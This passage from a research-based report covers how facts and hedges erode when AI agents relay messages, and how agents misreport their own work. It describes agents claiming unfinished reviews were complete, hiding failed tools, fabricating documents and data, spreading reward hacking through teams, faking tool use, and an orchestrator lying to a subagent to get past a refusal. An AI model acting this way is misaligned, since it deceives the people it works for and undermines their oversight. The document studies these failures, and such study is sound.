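In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started with an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They marked 26 facts in it, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges (words that express doubt, such as "likely"). The first AI agent received the story and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. That agent saw only the resulting message and received the same instruction. They ran this 100-relay chain 100 times. Every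 agent was a fresh copy of the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the number of facts levelled off at about nine. Had the rate of loss been constant, a chain that was down to nine facts after 20 relays would have had almost none left after 100. The final messages were only about 50 words long, so later agents had little left to cut, as in Allport and Postman's human chains.

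The city's name survived in every chain, and the sum of money usually did. Between a quarter and a half of people's names survived. Fewer than a quarter of the hedges, quotations and percentages lasted to the end, and half of the hedges were gone after a single relay. Attributions also survived poorly. Only 1% of people who read a version from the end of a chain could name the councillor who had opposed the plan. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version.

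A relay that drops a hedge can make a forecast sound like a fact. In the library story, a councillor warned that the budget was likely to increase, and without "likely" the increase sounds certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this separately with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absurdly sure. On a ten-point scale of how certain the text sounded, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all of them ended close to 4.4. The chains made tentative claims sound more certain, by up to 1.8 points, and the boldest claims less certain, by up to 2.6. For someone reading status reports, the main danger is that a guess and a test result will sound equally reliable.

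Readers rated the relayed sweetener texts as more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for a hesitant text and 0.9 for an assertive one. This may partly be because the originals were deliberately extreme. The memory test used different texts, so the study does not show that people trusted a text more while learning less from it. Readers of the shortened library story did notice that it gave them too little information.

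When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the more persuasive ones survived better than the weaker. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when relayed alone, but only 14% when relayed with three others. A minor warning may therefore survive better in its own message than at the end of a long report.

The other result concerns the last step, from an AI agent to a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed an anxious social media post about changing jobs, and 96% of the versions still read as anxious after 100 relays. They then told a final agent to share the message with a human reader. Only 27% of the resulting versions read as anxious, while 55% read as hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful encourages this shift. The result resembles the mum effect, but embarrassment can't explain it here. If the same thing happens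 with status reports, several agents could relay a concern intact and the last could still leave it out of the summary for the minister.

### The effect of the instruction

Some earlier chains were much more faithful. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses AI agents to simulate human societies, attributes this to the instructions. The audit team repeated a 2025 experiment in which 15 agents relayed a message, each instructed to convey it "as accurately as possible". When the team removed those words, the messages drifted from the original faster. The difference between the chains without those words and chains told to be as inaccurate as possible was not statistically significant, but it came close, so the result is weak evidence that the two kinds of chain behave alike.

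The objection is serious for researchers who want to know how agents behave when left to themselves, or who treat them as stand-ins for people. It matters less to someone building a delegation chain, who can ask for accuracy and benefits if asking works. But the objection also applies to prompts that encourage omission. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts", which allowed every agent to drop the rest.

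A principal who delegates a task usually wants a status report shorter than the work itself, so the agent must decide what is important. To do that, it has to guess what the principal will do with the report. A fixed list of questions can remove some of that guesswork and also helps to catch omissions. The principal can also ask the agent to keep every expression of doubt.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested relays in which each agent had to pass on a complete brief. The brief contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. After six relays, a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, preserved at least 97% of the facts in each of five message formats. A far smaller model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

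With the small model, the best format was ordinary prose plus an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. It preserved 96% of the facts after one relay and 82% after six. A fixed form with six headings did worse at first, because the small model lost 20% of the facts when filling it in. But over the next five relays, the form lost only five more percentage points, while the prose lost 14. Zeng estimates that the form would overtake the prose after nine or ten relays, more than any chain in the experiment had. For a chain of two or three layers, prose with a precise instruction seems the better choice.

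Real agents do more than relay messages, so Zeng also had the strong model work out which item in the brief was most urgent before passing the brief on. This hardly changed how many facts survived. The contrast with the library story suggests that a good model can copy reliably and loses information mainly when it has to select, although the two experiments used different models and texts.

### Errors from earlier in the chain

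Relays that copy faithfully also copy mistakes. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name survived in unaltered chains. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Nothing in the brief could have revealed the right name, so the experiment does not show whether agents would correct a mistake they could notice.

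Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, gave later agents those means. Four agents worked in turn on a mathematical word problem. The first extracted the figures, the second set up the calculation, the third did it and the fourth wrote out the answer. Bu and colleagues inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message, then varied how many of the later agents could see the original problem. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, on 120 problems:

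| Later agents who saw the problem | Correct answers without the fault | Correct answers with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% |
| Only the next one | 70% | 53% |
| All three | 87% | 60% |

Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to the next agent. With the fault present, accuracy also rose in the three other models when all later agents could see the problem. When Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks, most of the benefit disappeared, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

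Giving agents all the earlier messages instead of the original problem did not help, because those messages included the fault. Adding an agent to inspect the work helped only if that agent could see the problem. When it could not, it changed no answers in two of the models. In the other two, it lowered accuracy by 13 and 19 percentage points when there was no fault to find. A reviewer who sees only the reports can therefore make things worse. HS2's many reviewers similarly added little while they all relied on the same figures.

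These results don't apply directly to status reports. An agent who sees the original mathematical problem has everything needed to redo the work, so it can ignore a faulty message and start again. The minister's order to move the licence records, however, doesn't show whether the old records open. To check that independently, an agent needs access to the database, which removes the limit set by the data processing inequality.

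The models were also fairly small, and Bu and colleagues turned off their extended reasoning. A single Qwen3-14B agent that received the whole problem got 83% right, compared with 57% for a chain of four agents that each saw only the previous message. No version of the chain reliably beat a single agent, so the best remedy for these problems was to give them to one agent.

### Handing over unfinished work

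Zeng's agents relayed facts that somebody had already written down, but people and AI agents often have to report on a problem they only partly understand. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small puzzles whose rules the agents had to discover. In one puzzle, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each puzzle's rules fit into 300 characters, and an agent that receives them almost always succeeds.

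In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts at a puzzle and remembered them all. In the other, eight agents made one attempt each and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so a note was useful only if it explained the rules.

All six models did worse in a chain of agents passing notes than as a single agent that remembered its own attempts. Depending on the model, between 19% and 48% of the gain from remembering was lost in the chain. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt, and for the other two it did worse.

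Liu then changed one feature of the handover at a time. The table gives average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four attempts, on the ten puzzles where its loss was largest:

| What each new agent received | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the records of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full records and no note | 4.29 |
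| No handover, because one agent made every attempt | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full records did as well as the agent that had made the attempts. Summarising the records once lowered the score by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that also summarised the full records less well. These figures exaggerate the loss because they come from each model's worst puzzles. Across all 56 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 0.64 points, and repeated summarising accounted for about 60% of that.

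According to Liu, an agent leaves out observations whose importance it cannot yet see. Suppose one worker on the licence project sees a few old records fail and blames the network, and the next worker sees a few others fail and does the same. Neither reports the failures. Someone who knew about both sets of failures might have noticed that all the records came from the same county.

This also explains why better instructions did not help here. Liu asked the agents to keep a list of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, slightly less than with the plain request. Instructing an agent to preserve every fact does not enable it to recognise a clue. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score to 3.83, probably because the agents had room to include observations they could not explain.

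Agents also rarely corrected false statements in the notes they received, even after making their own attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 16% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 20%. False statements were rare, however, and most of the trouble came from rules that no agent had discovered. Handovers caused little or no loss in puzzles that a model could solve within two attempts. They may therefore do the most harm on tasks that a model can only just manage, and as models improve, those will be harder tasks.

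Human chains may do better. In a 2021 experiment that Liu's design follows, people who left messages for the next player of a video game learned roughly as fast as individuals playing alone. But the people in those chains could also pass on a route through the game, and a route would have been useless in Liu's puzzles.

### Missing facts and misread facts

Splitting evidence among agents can make their decisions much less accurate. In HiddenBench, a test that Chu and Shen (2026) describe in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, teams whose members each held part of the evidence were right 30% of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent that had all of it. Because the final answers do not show whether the necessary facts were missing from the messages or reached an agent that failed to use them, Chu and Shen designed experiments to distinguish the two.

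Some kinds of report cannot convey the necessary fact, even when every agent reports accurately. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent can truthfully report only a 50% chance that they match. Combining the reports still gives 50%, whereas sharing the connector types would show whether they match. In a more complicated version, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications gave it in all 60. A dashboard that shows only each team's confidence has the same weakness, because two teams can each be right that their own part works even when the parts do not fit together.

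In other cases, the sender could have included the fact but did not know that anyone needed it. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of error codes and told another which code mattered. When the first agent's side had to send part of the manual without knowing which code mattered, the final reader was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent asked first, the reader was right in all 100. Asking first no longer helped when a more compact notation let the whole manual fit into the message. A director whose team leader has room for only a short report should therefore ask "Have you tested the records from before 1990?" instead of "How is it going?"

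An answer may not show that a fact was missing. With the smaller of their two main models, Chu and Shen found 18 errors in conversations where the question had never reached the final reader. The reader gave 17 of these wrong answers with complete certainty.

Finally, a reader can receive all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries together with the question, and it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When they let it reason for longer about the same messages, it got all 25 right. A longer report would not have helped, because the model already had everything it needed and had misread the table. This differs from the executives in the surveys who understood a warning and dismissed it.

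### How closely the experiments resemble real systems

Few real systems would pass a message through 100 identical agents that can consult nothing else. An orchestrator and its subagents often form only two or three layers. Bu and colleagues point out that none of the widely used frameworks for building teams of agents limits each agent to the previous agent's message by default. For example, some pass along the whole conversation, and others let agents read from a shared pool of messages.

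Even a short chain can lose the details that a principal most needs. Half of the hedges in the library story disappeared at the first relay, so stopping after three relays instead of 100 would not have saved them. The first summary in a real system may also leave out much more. Ghafouri and Ferrara's first agent had to condense 195 words, whereas a subagent may have to condense hours of work into a page.

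There can also be more summaries than layers. An agent that works for longer than its memory allows may condense its notes, continue from the summary, and later condense that summary with any new notes. Liu found this to be the harmful way of working. An orchestrator with one layer of subagents can therefore resemble a long chain if it runs for several days, although, unlike the agents that relayed the library story, it keeps receiving new information.

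The biggest difference is that agents in real systems have access to the files, which should make those systems more reliable than these chains, but only if the agents open the files. In Liu's experiment, the agents had the full records in front of them when they wrote the better notes. An orchestrator that has to look up its subagents' records may skip that step to save time.

Real chains may also mix strong and weak models, since relaying messages through a small model saves money. In Zeng's experiment, the small model lost more facts in one relay than the strong model lost in six, whichever format they used. A single small model could therefore account for most of the loss in an otherwise reliable chain, like the careless layer in the example of the red projects.

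## Tests of whether AI agents report their own work truthfully

In the relay experiments, AI agents passed on what others had told them. The agent doing the task writes the first report in the chain, and that report can describe steps the agent never took. Researchers test for this by giving an agent a task and comparing the transcript with the agent's final message.

### Tasks with broken tools and missing files

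Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when they cannot do as instructed. They judge success twice, once from the agent's final report and once from the record of its actions, and score each as 1 for success or 0 for failure. They use the term "agentic upward deception" for any case in which

score from the report > score from the record

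When a task is scored only as a success or a failure, a report overstates the result if it describes a success and the record shows a failure. An agent that guesses an answer still counts as honest if it says that it guessed.

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks, each with one of five obstacles:

- The agent could not open the file it needed to read.
- The file opened but did not contain the answer.
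- The file would not open, but another with a similar name in the same folder seemed to contain the answer.
- The agent had to download a document but had no download tool.
- The document it had to download did not exist.

The tests covered 11 models that were popular in 2025, all since superseded. On average, the agents did not report an unreadable file in 63% of cases or a missing answer in 76%. When a similar file was available, they used it without saying so 54% of the time. When they had no download tool, they did not report the failed download in 72% of cases, and in 22% they wrote the document themselves and presented it as the download. When the document did not exist, these figures were 61% and 45%.

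When a file was unreadable, GPT-4.1 hid the problem in 28% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 98%. GPT-5 also often wrote substitute documents, but when the original did not exist, it always disclosed that its version was synthetic.

The wording of the task also affected reporting. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice. For the three models that Guo and colleagues studied further, removing this requirement reduced the share of failures that went unreported from 88–95% to 48–73%. A multiple-choice format gives an agent no way to report that it could not open a file, much as the Army's training reports gave company commanders no safe way to admit that they had not complied. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but the three models still left 25–50% of failures unreported.

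### Reviews that the agents could have finished

Sabotaged tasks show how agents respond to an obstacle they cannot overcome, but in ordinary work the obstacle is often just that the task is long and tedious. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests the second case with OverclaimBench, five reviews that an agent could complete with the tools it had.

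Each review covered between 100 and 519 files. Agents had to check the security of a billing service, the set-up of a company's servers, a payments program before its release, a collection of mathematical proofs, or a software team's list of planned work. In every review, each of the main models could take in the text of all the files at once. The instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, which gave them a clear opportunity to admit that they had not read everything.

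Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, running each review 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript and counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file. If the agent had left any file unopened, an AI judge classified what the agent had told the user. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files to see whether the agents would find them.

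| Result of the run | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32% | 32% |
| Agent admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 13% | 77% |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 213 | 19% | 42% |
| Agent falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% | 58% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading, through either an overclaim or an omission. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if every agent that opened all the files had said so, more than half of the claims to have read every file would have been false.

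In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. A true report could also mislead by leaving something out. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, which it had, but compiling a program doesn't require reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of the files. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in another run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the largest group it had left unread.

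A false claim can hide missed defects. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the work was thorough, but the principal can learn from it that someone still has to read the rest.

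These figures probably understate how often agents exaggerate their reading, because an agent can open a file without reading all of it. Of the runs in which an agent opened every file, 18% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reported having read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and its report did not count as an overclaim.

### Requiring agents to delegate

An orchestrator could easily divide a long review by giving each subagent a share of the files. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this improves the work and the reports. They ran six models on the same five reviews, for a total of 1,200 runs. The instructions required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

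| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 87% | 97% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews with an honest report | 66 | 12 |

Delegation improved the work and reduced the total number of misleading reports by a third, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, delegation made the user less likely to hear about it. Depending on the model, teams hid the gap in 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews.

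This does not prove that delegating makes an agent less honest, because the two halves of the experiment had different sets of incomplete reviews. If subagents mostly helped complete reviews where a lone agent would have admitted a gap, a larger share of the reviews still incomplete would be misleading, even if no agent became more inclined to mislead. Some of the percentages are also based on few cases, such as Claude Opus 5's 83%, which is five reviews out of six.

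The orchestrator may also have been sincerely mistaken. Smyth and colleagues combined the transcripts of the orchestrator and its subagents to determine which files the team had opened. If a subagent skipped ten files but reported reading them, the orchestrator could pass on that claim without seeing any evidence against it. The results do not show how many of the false claims began with a subagent. Either way, the user received a false report, and the orchestrator could have prevented it by checking its subagents' records.

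One of the best reviews came from an orchestrator, Claude Fable 5, that did some checking of its own. It divided the payments program among six subagents, which read every line, and reported that it had then checked each serious finding against the program. It found all four planted defects.

An orchestrator can also give its subagents false information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a subagent that refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. The orchestrator then started a new subagent and falsely told it that the message came from the user and that the user had written the comments. A safeguard blocked the attempt. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

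### How far the results apply

Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably lead to overclaims. The rates therefore apply to long reviews with scattered evidence, not to everything an agent does. Severe misrepresentation of success appears to be much rarer in real use, occurring in around 2% of the sessions examined in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

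The reviews were developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for that model. Ranking the models is therefore risky, although Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest share of misleading reports.

The use of an AI judge is a limited problem. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did not decide which files an agent had opened. When Smyth and colleagues had it classify each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. This consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because the judge could make the same mistake all eight times.

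AI companies report better results for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OverclaimBench. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unmentioned. Both comparisons used the models' highest reasoning setting.

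Anthropic searched the training records of its models for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. It found them in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same kinds of task. A model can have a low rate on this measure and still overclaim often in long reviews. Claude Fable 5's rate over its whole training was only about 0.20%, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. Anthropic's measure covers many kinds of task and counts only clear-cut cases. Running OverclaimBench on the newer models would better test whether they have improved on long reviews.

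### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both based on how developers train models. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, then they score the attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

One possibility is that the scoring rewards apparent success. If the grader sees only the final report, a model may score higher by confidently claiming to have read everything than by admitting that it skipped something. The model then learns to make the claim, just as workers learn to report batches as finished, whether or not they are, if their team leader praises those reports without checking the batches.

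There is some evidence that this happens. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite experiments in which training on human ratings made models better at persuading evaluators without making their answers correspondingly more accurate. In a more extreme case, investigated by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use by agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Comparing agents' reports with their transcripts is a less secure check if agents can fake transcript entries.

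The other possibility is that training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. This could lead to false reports even if no grader ever rewarded one. If every training task was short enough that the model always finished it, a model that had learned "finish, then report" would have behaved the same way and received the same scores as one that had learned "report that you finished". They would differ only later, on a task so long that finishing it took much more effort than claiming to have finished.

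The evidence for this explanation is weaker. It fits the finding that simpler reviews did not reliably produce overclaims, but so does the idea that graders reward apparent success, since an agent that finishes an easy review has no failure to hide. Anthropic's training records show that false reports occur, although rarely. To distinguish the explanations, a developer would need to check whether those reports scored higher than honest admissions of failure in similar cases.

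Guo and colleagues add a cause of concealment that does not depend on the final score. When a tool fails mid-task, the agent often receives only a short error message, with no instruction about what to do next, so it may treat the error as a minor setback and continue. This would help explain why explicitly instructing agents to report problems reduced concealment so much in their experiments.

In the delegation experiment, the more capable models in both the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than the less capable ones to admit that a review was incomplete. OpenAI had trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks before it released the GPT-5.6 models, but these still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

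### Whether to call it deception

Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to make them believe something false, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues measure what an agent is trying to do. Guo and colleagues define "deception" by the mismatch between report and record, and they acknowledge that it can arise without any explicit aim to deceive. Smyth and colleagues prefer "overclaim" and "misleading", which describe the report without implying a motive.

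Some of the transcripts look like deception. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched for the dose of a medicine, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent had the correct information and reported something else. Creating a false document under the requested filename is also hard to call an honest mistake.

Other false reports look more like carelessness. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it often described the faulty step in its correct form and then stated that every step was justified. It had apparently recognised a familiar argument and reported what the proof should have contained. People make similar mistakes when they proofread their own writing.

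The direction of the errors is another clue, as it was with the pollution auditors. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build and improve other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests a bias towards claiming success, though such a bias can come from training without any plan to deceive. The false reports were not flattering in every detail. One agent reported that two test scores had stayed at zero throughout, when one had reached 36, but it also left out four tests on which its work had made the results worse.

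Tests for fabricated data come closer to measuring deception in the ordinary sense. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had models help with simulated research on AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in a further 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

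A principal who relies on a false report suffers the same harm whether the agent was careless or trying to mislead. The motive is more useful for predicting how the agent will respond to closer checking. A careless agent will probably keep making false claims that are easy to catch, whereas one that is trying to mislead may learn to make them harder to catch.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

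The agents in these tests could not see how other agents had reported similar work. In a team, agents can often see both those reports and which ones the principal accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted a correct program that failed the test or reported the fault. A cheating agent got a false pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Researchers call this reward hacking.

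Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna for most of the experiments. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had labelled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether they passed the tests. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

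Of the agents shown a record that included a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those shown a record of only honest work.

An accepted cheat might lead other agents to cheat because it suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows them how. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% with one added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Even then, most agents copied code that they had reason to believe was unacceptable. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

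A warning worked best before the cheat had been approved. When an honest teammate used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did if it labelled the cheat as accepted. NASA's managers similarly found it harder to treat O-ring damage as a reason to stop once they had accepted it on earlier flights.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried a label, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

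The evidence is less clear on whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against generalising from this result, because in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments were also limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

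Cheating can start and spread without a planted example. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that redefining the symbols in a theorem made an unproved conjecture trivially true. The checking program accepted the false proofs, and the system automatically added them to a shared library, where other agents copied the method. Within 85 minutes of the start, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Other agents challenged the cheating without human prompting. The agents had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

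## Records of AI agents in everyday use

In nearly all of these tests, researchers chose the tasks, often to make honest reporting difficult. Records of ordinary work show how agents report on jobs that people wanted done, and they reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because a task looks like a test. Most available records come from coding agents, which write and change software. Some programmers publish their sessions, which consist of their conversations with an agent and the commands it ran.

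Ordinary sessions have no planted defect for researchers to check the agent's report against. The record may also leave out the program, or what the developer did after the conversation ended. Rates of false reports differ greatly depending on whether researchers count them per session, per report or per complaint.

### Complaints from developers

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

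Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. At most 18% of the sessions contained a complaint about a false report, since some sessions may have had more than one. The share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because developers complain only about false reports that they notice.

In a typical case of misreporting, an agent reported that a test, upload or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. Misreporting made up 27% of the episodes when developers ran agents from the command line, and 20% when they used them inside a code editor. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks from the command line and work more closely with the agent in an editor. Delegation may therefore lead to more false reports, but the two groups also used different agents for different work.

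Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about misreporting rose. That share can rise without false reports becoming more common. For example, if complaints fell from 100 to 50 per 1,000 messages and the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 26%, complaints about misreporting would fall from 20 to 13 per 1,000. Part of the rise may come from the growing number of command-line sessions. The share also rose within each type of session, but not by a statistically significant amount.

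### What the false reports got wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined some of these episodes more closely. They selected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. An admission is weak evidence by itself, because models sometimes give in to a user who is mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the claims with the records of the work, and could classify 339 of 395. Some claims belong to more than one category:

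| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of a sound problem as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check was of an older one |

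In many cases, agents that overstated their results had done real work. One agent repaired a plugin that had been freezing a program at startup. It tested the plugin alone, with a simulated stand-in for the rest of the program, and the test passed. The agent then assured the user that the program would start without freezing, but it froze on the next attempt. A principal who asked only whether the test had passed would have received a true but unhelpful answer. The minister has the same problem if the team leader tests the licence database using only recent records.

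Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The median was three, and about a tenth of cases took nine or more. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, excluding the time users spent reading and thinking. The false report did not cause all of this extra work, because the task would have needed finishing or repairing after an honest report too. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some were presumably annoyed that the software did not work, regardless of what the agent had reported.

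Because the cases that users noticed can't be used to estimate how often reports are wrong, Yang and colleagues also took a random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. This standard is strict, because one such claim was enough to count a report, and the reports averaged nearly six claims that could be checked against the records. The figure applies only to the sample and is not an estimate for all reports, partly because a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be chosen than one from a session with few.

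### How many cases are severe

A miscounted task list is much less serious than an untested program that customers are already using. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, separated severe cases from the rest. It covered about 8,600 sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work.

An AI judge looked for "overselling", which means giving a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the record supports. A case was severe if the misrepresentation was blatant or had serious consequences, for example if the agent hid that untested code had gone into live use. A second model then argued the agent's side in each severe case and could overturn the verdict.

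The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The study's headline rate of around 2% for severe overselling applies only to the public sessions, and the rate for both groups together is about 1%. The difference could come from the tasks, the models or how closely people supervised them.

In some severe cases, an agent reported that a reviewer had approved its work before the review was finished, or invented a person's approval. In another case, an agent was supposed to ask the user questions about planned software, but the question tool malfunctioned and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent recorded specific choices, which the user had never made, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

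False approvals are especially harmful in a delegation chain because they make a check that never happened look complete. It is as if the team leader reported back-checks that nobody had done, and the director cancelled the next round as a result.

The count of severe cases is probably too low. Transluce told the judge not to speculate when the record was unclear, and not to call a false claim severe if the agent seemed to believe it and had some basis for doing so. Omissions were also hard to detect, since finding one can require checking the whole session.

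All three studies use sessions from SWE-chat, so their results are not independent. The collection also includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions between January and April 2026. In Transluce's sample, 78% of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### What users call a failure

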